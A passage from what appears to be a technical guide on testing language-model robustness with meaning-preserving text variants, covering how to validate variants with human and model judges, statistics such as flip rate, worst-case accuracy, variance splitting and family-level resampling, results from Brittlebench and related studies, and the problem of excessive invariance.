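κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ 0.16.

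A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these readers hardly agree on what makes a variant invalid. Average ratings can hide this kind of disagreement. In the study by Morris and colleagues, on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common of the five possible ratings.

Model judges can check far more variants than people. The judge should come from a different model family than the writer of the variants and the models under test, since related models may miss the same problems. A simple similarity score can't replace a judge, since BAE required high similarity between sentences and people still rejected nearly all its replacements.

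*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter automatic filter, which uses a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. The filter checks that the variant follows from the original and that the original follows from the variant. If the original is "Ann sold three red bikes and a blue one", the first check alone would accept the variant "Ann sold three red bikes". The reverse check rejects this variant because it doesn't mention the blue bike.

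Finally, the tester should plant some variants that are deliberately invalid, along with some that are certainly valid, and see how the judge handles them. Let s be the share of the valid controls that the judge passes, c the share of the invalid controls, and r the share of the real variants. Then r = (1 − v)s + vc, which gives

v = (s − r) / (s − c).

Suppose the judge passes 99% of the valid controls, 50% of the invalid ones and 95% of the real variants. The estimate of v, the share of real variants that are invalid, is (0.99 − 0.95)/(0.99 − 0.50), or about 8%, although the judge rejected only 5%. About 4% of the variants it passed are invalid. These estimates hold only if the faults planted in the invalid controls resemble the mistakes the transformation makes, such as dropping a condition or writing "at least" in place of "at most", because a judge that catches all nonsense may still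 miss those.

### A worked example: perturber

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) applies several of these checks to a program that makes text variants. The program offers 68 kinds of change in 11 families, including typing errors, look-alike letters, altered layout and paraphrases by a language model. Tran rightly tested the program before reporting any full study of the models it is meant for. The checks exposed two defects, which Tran corrected.

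Llama-3.3-70B, a different model from the one that wrote the paraphrases, judged whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. It judged each pair three times, but at its least random setting, so the repeats add little.

A judge could reach a high pass rate by approving variants that are almost identical to the originals, so Tran also measured edit distance. This is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled here for length. The median was 0.13 for the character family and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts had changed. Tran describes edit distance as nearly independent of the judge's verdicts, but the rank correlation was −0.37, which is not very close to zero. Still, this check needs a measure that does not depend on a model's assessment of meaning, and edit distance meets that requirement.

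Tran reports the scores by family, which is much more useful than one overall figure. The judge found the same meaning in every pair from the layout, padding and normalisation families (normalisation covers changes such as writing out an abbreviation). For word-level changes the rate was 0.74. It was low for three other families, and Tran gives a different reason for each:

| Family | Example of a change | Tran's explanation for the low score |
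|---|---|---|
| Character | Replacing letters with look-alikes | The text looks very different, but a person can still read it |
| Context | Adding an urgent plea before the question | The judge treats the plea as part of the message |
| Schema | Reordering a formal description of data | Only one or two of the source texts were in this format |

These explanations are plausible, but no people took part in this check. A low score can mean that either the variants or the judge is faulty, and human readers would have to decide which. The explanation for the context family also suggests that the judge was asked the wrong question. Adding an urgent plea to a question about the capital of France may change the message, but it doesn't change the right answer. Asking whether the right answer had changed, as Romanou and colleagues did, would have avoided the problem.

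As a negative control, Tran used changes that are not supposed to preserve the text's content, such as adding hidden instructions. The judge found the same meaning in 15% of these pairs, compared with an average of 67% for the changes that are supposed to preserve it, so it does not approve everything. But an added instruction is easier to notice than a subtle shift in the question. The judge approved a paraphrase of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", even though the answer to the paraphrase is unlikely to be "Paris".

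All 313 pairs came from only six source texts, and Tran says the scores show that the method works but not how reliable each change is. Anyone who uses the program for a real benchmark should repeat the checks on that benchmark's own items, with human readers and subtler controls.

### Disputed variants and the opposite bias

Competent readers will still disagree about some variants after discussion. The tester needs a rule for handling these before running any model, because the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose readers examine 200 variants and find 170 valid, 12 invalid and 18 disputed. The model gives the expected answer to 160 of the valid variants and 9 of the disputed ones. On 7 other disputed variants, it gives an answer that at least one reader defended.

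| Treatment of the disputed variants | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 160/170 = 94.1% |
| Keep them, with the old answer as the only right one | 169/188 = 89.9% |
| Keep them, and accept any answer that a reader defended | 176/188 = 93.6% |

If the model scored 95% on the source items, the second row shows a loss of five points and the other two show almost none. It is usually best to leave disputed variants out of the main result, since their expected answer is in doubt, and to report how many there were and the score with them included. If readers also disagree about the source item, the transformation did not cause the problem, and the source item and all its variants should be removed. An invalid variant whose new answer is clear can be used in a different test, which checks whether the model notices the change.

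Like the older picture filter that Dünkel and colleagues tested, a strict filter can remove valid variants that are merely difficult. Suppose 90 of 100 variants are valid, and 20 of those are hard. The model gets all 70 easy ones and 10 of the hard ones right, so its true accuracy on valid variants is 80/90, or 89%. A filter then removes the 10 invalid variants, but also 12 of the hard ones. If the model gets half of the remaining 8 hard ones right, it scores 74/78, or 95%. All the remaining variants are valid, but the filter has removed 6 of the model's 10 errors on valid variants.

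Hauser and colleagues object that the similarity limits Morris and colleagues chose, which are set where people agree on average, also exclude replacements that people accepted at lower scores. The filter in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* may also exclude useful variants. Besides checking meaning, it rejects a variant if the text is much less predictable to a language model than the source item. This removes garbled sentences, but it can also remove unusual wording that the tester wants to try. Grammar checkers can also be unreliable. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, one found errors in 17.7% of the variants, while people reported new errors in 40.6%.

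A tester can measure this bias by having people read a random sample of the rejected variants as well as the accepted ones. If many of the rejected variants are valid, the tester can restore them or loosen the filter, and should report the model's accuracy on them separately. The models under test should have no part in the filtering. The filter that Tian and colleagues used in their steering tests was weak because it involved those models.

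## Measuring the effect of the variants

Once the checks are done, the tester runs the model and records its right and wrong answers in a grid, with one row per family. Several numbers can summarise this grid, and they can support different conclusions. Here is an invented example with four source items and four variants of each.

| Source item | Model's answer to the source item | Variants answered correctly |
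|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 of 4 |
| B | Wrong | 0 of 4 |
| C | Right | 2 of 4 |
| D | Wrong | 3 of 4 |

The mean accuracy change is the accuracy on the variants minus the accuracy on the source items. The model gets 9 of the 16 variants right (56%) and 2 of the 4 source items (50%), so the change is about +6 points, meaning the model does better on average after the edits.

The flip rate measures how often an edit changes the model's result. If the tester counts changes in correctness, the rate is 5/16, or 31%, because the model's result on two variants of C and three of D differs from its result on the source item. Counting changes in the answer itself could give a higher figure, because the model may have given several different wrong answers to B and its variants.

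Worst-case accuracy is the share of families in which the model answers every member correctly. Only family A qualifies, so worst-case accuracy is 1/4. This measure suits someone who needs a right answer however the question is worded.

Within-family variance measures how much the model's results differ across the variants of one item. If the model gets a share p of an item's variants right, the variance for that item is p(1 − p). This is zero for A and B, 1/4 for C and 3/16 for D, so the average is 7/64, or about 0.11. Variance is harder to interpret than the other three numbers, but a tester can split it into parts with different causes.

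### Breaks and repairs

Call it a break when the model gets the source item right and the variant wrong, and a repair when the reverse happens. If b is the share of variants with a break and r the share with a repair, then

mean accuracy change = r − b,

flip rate = r + b.

In the example, b is 2/16 and r is 3/16. With 100 breaks and 100 repairs among 1,000 variants, the mean change would be zero and the flip rate 20%. A tester who reported only the mean change would conclude that the edits had no effect.

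Real models come close to this. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They asked each model every question 20 times with these words and 20 times without them, and calculated how far its accuracy on each question moved in either direction. They also estimated how much movement chance alone would produce. The figures below are in percentage points, for models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

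| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Average movement per question | Movement expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on individual questions changed about twice as much as chance would explain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored higher with the nonsense than without it. Most of the change came from a minority of questions, which differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. If the nonsense had made certain questions harder for every model, the models would have lost accuracy on the same questions. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning removed much of the instability, but its accuracy on some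 questions still fell sharply.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose there are several items with k variants each. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers variant j of item i correctly and 0 if it does not. Let pᵢ be the model's accuracy on the variants of item i, and p its accuracy on all the variants. Then

Yᵢⱼ − p = (pᵢ − p) + (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

Square both sides and average over all items and variants. The left side becomes the total variance of Y. The right side has two squares and a cross term, 2(pᵢ − p)(Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ). For any one item, the differences Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ add up to zero, so the cross term disappears. This leaves

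Var(Y) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part is large when some items are much harder for the model than others. The second part, the within-family variance, is large when the model gets some variants of an item right and others wrong. In the example, the total variance is 9/16 × 7/16 = 63/256. The item part is 35/256 and the variant part is 28/256, so the variant part makes up 28/63, or 4/9, of the total.

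That share is easy to misread because a very good model can have a high one. Suppose two models are tested on 100 items with ten variants each. The first gets one variant wrong in each of ten families and everything else right. Its accuracy is 99%, its within-family variance is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, and its total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the share is 91%. The second gets every variant of 50 items right and every variant of the other 50 wrong. Its share is zero, but it is the worse model, with an accuracy of 50%. The tester should therefore report the within-family variance and the accuracy along with the share. With k variants per item, this calculation also underestimates the within-family variance, giving on average only (k − 1)/k of the true value, which is half when k is 2.

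There is also a third source of variance, since a language model can answer the same text differently on different occasions. If qᵢⱼ is the probability that the model answers variant j of item i correctly, applying the same argument again gives

Var(Y) = item part + variant part + average of qᵢⱼ(1 − qᵢⱼ),

where the first two parts now refer to differences in these probabilities. The last part is run-to-run noise. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on every variant of every item, so that neither the item nor the wording makes any difference. With many variants and one run of each, the within-family variance will be about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the whole of the total variance. A tester with only that run would blame all of it on the wording. Repeating each variant several times makes it possible to estimate the noise and subtract it.

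### Worst-case accuracy and the number of variants

Worst-case accuracy falls as families get larger, even if the edits have no effect on the model's error rate. A model that makes independent errors on 5% of inputs gets all ten variants of an item right with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Its worst-case accuracy of 60% then adds no information to its 95% accuracy on single inputs. Worst-case accuracy becomes informative when the tester reports the size of the families and compares the accuracy with what independent errors would give.

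*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with current models. Its benchmark has 136 families of four questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The variants keep the logic of the source item, though the answer may change. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these runs to estimate the probability that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

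| Model | Average accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had an average probability of 93.8% of answering a question correctly on all four attempts. If success on one question were independent of success on the others in its family, the model would get all 16 answers right 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time. The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Most of the fall from 95.6% therefore came from isolated failures, and the model rarely lacked the ability that a whole family tested. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

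However, different models often failed the same question, so these failures were not entirely random. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant. A tester who sees this has reason to reread that variant. Kelly and colleagues had already checked the family by hand and found the question clear, so this variant may be harder than the others.

The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it, so scores on a random set of easy questions would be higher. Human raters also made mistakes, individually getting 90.8% of the source items right. A person who made independent errors at that rate would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 68% of the time.

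### How much changes without any edit

The flip rate needs a baseline too. If a model answers an item correctly with probability p on each attempt, two attempts at the unchanged item will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9, that is 18%, so a tester who finds a flip rate of 18% on such items has found no effect. The tester can measure the baseline by giving the model the unchanged source item several times and recording how often its result changes.

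Averaging the absolute changes has the same problem, because chance differences can't cancel out without their signs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and answers it 20 times in each of two conditions. Its two scores will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the conditions are identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted the change they expected by chance alone.

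Measuring the loss only on the worst-affected questions exaggerates it, because some questions are selected partly by chance. The tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which GPT-5.4 lost most had an average loss of 36.8 points, but choosing the worst tenth would have produced an apparent loss of 10.6 points even without any nonsense text. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that the same lucky or unlucky answers did not affect both steps. The average loss measured this way was 29.0 points.

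The noise can be small when the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is zero. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times at this setting on each of 150 tasks, which required calling the right software functions with the right arguments. The results switched between right and wrong over the ten runs on only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks.

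They then made four harmless changes to the requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy was 80.7% with extra spacing removed and 81.7% with neutral labels around the request. The published accuracies and standard deviation imply that the result differed in 32 of 750 matched pairs, 20 in one direction and 12 in the other. That is 4.3% of pairs, whereas 2.7% of tasks changed result at all across ten unedited runs. The edits probably had some effect, but each task appears in five of the pairs, so the 32 changes could come from as few as seven tasks.

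Lowering the temperature just to reduce noise is a bad idea because it changes the model under test and can make the average score less precise (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Suppose a model's probabilities of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4.

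Miller recommends repeating the questions instead. With n independent questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average run-to-run variance / K) / n.

In the same example, the run-to-run variance is 1/6 at the normal temperature. Asking every question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

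A tester can also run the whole analysis on data with no effect in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent for variants is to label one set of unedited runs "source" and another "variant". The analysis is faulty if it finds a difference between them more often than its stated error rate.

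Any rewording may flip some answers, so testers need a further baseline, neutral paraphrases, before they can attribute flips to a particular feature of the edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested edits to medical triage cases, first against repeated answers to the unchanged text and then against paraphrases. Some edits had a larger effect than repetition but no larger than paraphrasing. If changing a patient's job from nurse to teacher alters 6% of the answers and a neutral paraphrase also alters 6%, the tester has no evidence that the job itself affected the answers.

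Many flips happen on items where the model was nearly undecided. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed answers mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities. The flip rate also fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. A difference in flip rate between a strong and a weak model therefore partly reflects their difference in accuracy.

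### Comparing in pairs

Every variant has a source item, and the tester should use that link when estimating uncertainty. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 source items right and 780 of their variants, one for each item. If the tester treats these as two unrelated groups of questions, the standard error of the 2-point difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/1000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1000) ≈ 1.8 points,

and the fall could easily be chance. But the same items appear on both sides. Suppose there were 60 breaks and 40 repairs. The difference in correctness is then −1 for 60 items, +1 for 40 and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard error of

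√((0.10 − 0.02²)/1000) ≈ 1.0 point.

The fall is now twice its standard error, which is the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. The tester gained this precision without running the model again.

Pairing also helps when two models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest difference between two typical models that would count as significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It was 11 points with one answer per problem and no pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers per problem. Averaging helps so much because run-to-run noise exceeded the variation between questions in most of the comparisons Wang examined.

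Comparing several models takes many tests, and some may look significant by chance. Six models form 15 pairs. If the models were equally good and the 15 tests independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that claims about rank need both pairing of results by question and a correction for the number of comparisons.

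### Counting families, not rows

A tester can make 50 variants of each of 100 items and have 5,000 results. These are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that can solve an item will tend to solve most of its variants. Let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same family, and suppose there are m families with k variants each. If each result has variance σ², the average of all of them has variance

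σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (mk).

With independent results, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. So the mk results carry as much information about average accuracy as

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For m = 100, k = 50 and ρ = 0.5, it is 5,000/25.5, or about 196. If accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 2.9 points, whereas a tester who counted rows would report 0.6. Making still more variants hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed m/ρ, which is 200 here. Doubling the number of source items would double it.

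Miller gives an example from MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so each family consists of translations of one problem. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the families gave 1.62. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 within families and an effective sample size of about 700. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

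The simplest way to get this right for any of the measures is to resample whole families:

1. Draw 100 families at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the results in each.
2. Calculate the measure, for instance the flip rate, on this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Zhang et al. and Kelly et al. both calculated their intervals this way. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate difficulty for each family. Neither method can make a test reliable if it has very few families, as in Tran's check of *perturber*, which used six source texts.

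The effective sample size above applies to average accuracy. For the mean accuracy change, the tester first subtracts each family's result on the source item from its accuracy on the variants. This removes much of the difficulty that the source item and its variants share. The precision of the mean change then depends on how much these differences vary between families, which resampling families also accounts for.

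### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues first posted in March 2026 and revised in October, applies several of these measures on a large scale. It has 15 kinds of edit in four groups:

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, dropped function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt |
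| Additions | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrases | New words, new sentence structure, or free rewriting |

The researchers applied the edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA) and ran smaller tests on HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer. The main experiments covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how many points each model lost on the multiple-choice benchmarks from the most harmful edit in each group.

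| Model | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each group, so they overstate the typical loss. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from runs of extra spaces but only 0.2 from spaces around punctuation. Its average loss over the six word-level edits was 3.2 points, and GPT-5's was 5.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are a lower limit on what it could do. In a separate test with three word-level edits, Claude Opus 4.5's loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

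The headline loss of about 21% is the 21.6-point drop in the bottom row. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. With worked examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered its score from 33.1% to 10.7%, which is worse than guessing, since most of the questions have four or five options. The scoring program accepted only an option inside a special marker, so the quotation marks probably stopped the model from giving its answer in the required form. Failing to follow the answer format is a real weakness, but it is different from misunderstanding the question.

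Romanou and colleagues checked 2,400 word-level variants of multiple-choice questions and found that only five had lost information. They did not check HumanEval, where word-level edits cut Llama 3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spacing into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run. A HumanEval problem includes the beginning of a program, and splitting a name there changes the code the model has to continue. I would not count these variants as valid without a separate check.

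A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours as a change. The rank correlation between the original and new order measures how large the change was. It is 1 if the order stays the same and 0.94 if one pair of neighbours swaps. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for new lines, so some kinds of edit changed the order much more than others. Romanou and colleagues did not run the unedited benchmarks a second time, so the share of changes that would have happened without any edit is unknown.

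The same gap affects their split of the variance. Differences between versions of the same item accounted for roughly half the total variance in most open-weight models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. With one run per variant, these figures include run-to-run noise, and the researchers rightly describe them as upper bounds on the effect of the edits. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, which they attribute to models having reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks. Guessing is another possible explanation for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because a model that guesses will get some versions of a question right and others wrong.

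The large differences between kinds of edit conflict with *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), which found that different kinds had largely equivalent effects. Differences in the strength of the edits may explain part of the disagreement. One edit in that study replaced spaces with tabs, while Brittlebench's typing-error setting gave every word a 50% chance of being damaged. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typing errors, accuracy fell fairly steadily. A ranking of edits by harm therefore applies only to the strengths the tester chose.

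## Agreement without correctness, and changes a model should notice

Accuracy, worst-case accuracy and counts of breaks and repairs require a known right answer for every item. A tester with unlabelled inputs can still make variants and count how often a model gives the same answer to an item and its variants. High agreement is a good sign in models that already do the task reasonably well. But a model can also keep its answer because it is insensitive to a change that should alter it, and invariance tests alone can't detect that.

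### What agreement can show without labels

Suppose a tester makes ten variants of an unlabelled photograph, and a model labels the eleven pictures "cow" eight times and "horse" three times. If every variant is valid, all eleven pictures have the same right answer, so the model has at most eight of them right. In general, let pⱼ(x) be the share of a family to which the model gives answer j. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, define neighbourhood invariance as the largest of these shares:

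μ(f, x) = maxⱼ pⱼ(x).

The model's accuracy on a family is the share of variants it labels correctly, which cannot exceed the share that received its most common label. Average neighbourhood invariance is therefore an upper limit on average accuracy across families of valid variants. If average invariance is 0.8, the model gets at least 20% of the inputs wrong, whatever the true labels are. Invariance sets no lower limit on accuracy, because all eight "cow" labels might be wrong.

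Ng and colleagues examined whether invariance also correlates with accuracy in practice. They tested 4,644 image and text classifiers on out-of-distribution data, using more than 100 pairs of training and test sources. For example, a model might be trained to predict star ratings from reviews of one type of product and then tested on reviews of another. Each family of inputs contained one original and ten random variants.

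They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' ranking by invariance with their ranking by accuracy. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of models, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if there is no relation. For versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, tau was 0.83 on product reviews, so the more invariant model was also the more accurate in about 92% of pairs. For image classifiers on several alternatives to the ImageNet test set, the highest tau was 0.72, which corresponds to about 86% of pairs.

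Ranking models this way requires no labels, but Ng and colleagues needed them to predict accuracy, because they fitted a straight line to the invariance and accuracy of other models on the same test data. The predictions for RoBERTa on product reviews were off by only 1.3 percentage points on average. The lowest average error was about 12 points on the ImageNet alternatives and about 30 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. Without labels, a tester can use the method to choose between models but not to estimate how accurate the chosen one is.

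Also in 2022, *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng) proposed a measure called effective invariance, which accounts for confidence. Let p be the probability the model assigns to its answer for the source item, and q the probability it assigns to its answer for the variant. Effective invariance is √(pq) if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Matching answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.6, while matching answers that both have a probability of 0.9 score 0.9.

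Deng and colleagues applied this to 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets, rotating the pictures by quarter turns or removing the colour. The correlation between a classifier's rotation score and its accuracy was around 0.9 on every set. They also tested an older measure, which compares the full lists of probabilities for the original and transformed pictures. The magnitude of its correlation with accuracy was 0.86 on ordinary photographs but only 0.17 on paintings, cartoons and similar images.

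Those high correlations could be due to the model's confidence rather than its agreement, because effective invariance combines the two. If the transformation left the picture unchanged, effective invariance would equal the model's confidence, and confident models are often accurate. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may not fit the pattern, because their rotation scores would be high however well they recognise objects.

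### Where the correlation fails

A model that labels every photograph "cow" has a neighbourhood invariance of 1, but its accuracy is only the share of photographs that show cows. Models rarely become this bad on familiar data, but they can come close on data very different from their training data.

Ng and colleagues simulated this with 200 small networks. Each learned from examples near one pole of a sphere in 16 dimensions to tell whether points lay inside or outside the sphere. On test points near that pole, the more invariant networks were also more accurate. The correlation fell to about zero an eighth of the way round the sphere, and beyond that the more invariant networks tended to be less accurate.

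Real data gave a milder version of the same result. Ng and colleagues trained models on general English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on clinical notes. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.25 for simple convolutional networks, depending on the transformation, and about 0.5 for RoBERTa for most transformations. The estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar data, where testers are most likely to lack labels.

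Invalid variants can also reverse the correlation. Tau was 0.67 when Ng and colleagues shifted digits slightly, but −0.32 when they flipped and cropped them. A mirror image of a 7 is not a digit, so even a good model has no correct label to keep.

A model can give the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated, just as it can across variants of the question. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test of 38 language models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading passage lowered accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the models' answers stayed consistent over five rounds, so a tester who checked only consistency would have missed the drop.

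### Excessive invariance

Excessive invariance is a model's failure to change its answer when the target property has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple task to show that a model can have this fault and still get nearly every ordinary test point right. The task is to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and each point has 500 coordinates. The model calculates a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates.

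Suppose the model answers "outer" when the distance it calculates exceeds 1.15. It then answers correctly for a point on the outer sphere whose ignored coordinates are all zero. We can move that point along the sphere until the visible coordinates contribute a length of 1 and the ignored ones 0.83. The point is still on the outer sphere, because √(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3, but the model wrongly changes its answer to "inner".

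Adding 0.83 in the ignored coordinates to a point on the inner sphere moves it to the outer sphere, but the model still calculates a distance of 1 and answers "inner". This time it should have changed its answer. Both faults come from the same ten coordinates, but an invariance test can reveal only the first. If all the source items came from the inner sphere, the model would pass every invariance test.

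Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned the two faults into definitions. Let x be an input that the model classifies correctly, and let x* be a changed version no further than ε from x under some measure of distance. In the report's notation for models and right answers, the two faults are:

| Fault | Model's answer | Right answer |
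|---|---|---|
| Excessive sensitivity | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Assumed to stay the same, because the change is small |
| Excessive invariance | f(x*) = f(x) | g(x*) ≠ g(x), and x* still has a right answer |

The assumption in the first row is the weak point. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers often measure a change by how much the pixels differ, and treat any change below a limit as a preserving transformation. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways. One change adds almost invisible random noise, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. The two changes are equally large by a standard measure of pixel distance, so any limit on that measure that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

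### Why no simple distance will do

A better measure of distance might seem to solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all the inputs with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. In symbols, whenever g(x₁) = g(x) and g(x₂) ≠ g(x),

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof has two halves.

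Suppose first that somebody has an aligned distance for handwritten digits and one labelled example of each digit from 0 to 9. They can classify a new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, a new image of a 3 must be closer to the example of a 3 than to any of the other nine. Ten labelled images are therefore enough to classify every new image correctly.

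For the other half, suppose we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, so a solution to either problem immediately gives a solution to the other.

The same difficulty affects the similarity scores that testers use to filter paraphrases. Inserting "not" changes very little of a sentence but can reverse its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. The lemma does not rule out all guarantees, though. Renaming a variable in a program is safe because of a rule about names that doesn't involve distance. A tester can also set a very low limit on pixel changes, which will admit few invalid variants but also few interesting ones.

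### A guarantee of the wrong thing

Tramèr and colleagues tested the practical consequences on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a network from other researchers that gave the right label for 87% of the test images with a mathematical guarantee that changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, would not alter its answer.

The researchers then looked for permitted changes that turned one digit into another. Their program took a training image of a different digit, lined it up with the test image using small shifts and rotations, and changed each pixel value in the test image by up to 0.4 towards the training image. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the same limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An image counted as changed if at least 70% of its labellers agreed on a new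 digit. The program succeeded on 37% of its 100 images, and the researcher on 88% of the 50 edited by hand.

The network agreed with people on only 60% of the program's images (63% in the paper's detailed results) and on 12% of those edited by hand, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten digits to choose from. Yet the network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, so a tester who used the original labels as the answer key would have reported an excellent score. The mathematical proof correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, including on images where it should have changed.

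Protecting a network against changes it should ignore made it worse at noticing changes that matter. Under an ordinary attack with the same limit, an unprotected network matched the original labels 0% of the time and a protected one, Binary-ABS, 60%. On the program's images that people had relabelled, the unprotected network agreed with people 51% of the time and Binary-ABS only 8%. Jacobsen and colleagues describe one way this can happen. If a network first rounds every pixel to black or white, raising pixels from 0.1 to 0.45 has no effect on it, although a person may see a new stroke.

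These are small networks from 2020 or earlier, tested on an unusually simple task, so the percentages do not apply to current models. But any model can be marked correct for missing a real change if the answer key is wrong.

### Pairing each variant with a change that matters

The remedy is to give the model two variants of each source item, one that preserves the answer and one that changes it. Take the question "Ann has 12 eggs and uses 5. How many does she have now?" Replacing "uses" with "eats" leaves the answer at 7, while replacing it with "buys" makes it 17. A model that ignores the verb fails the "buys" variant, and a model that changes its answer after every edit fails the "eats" variant.

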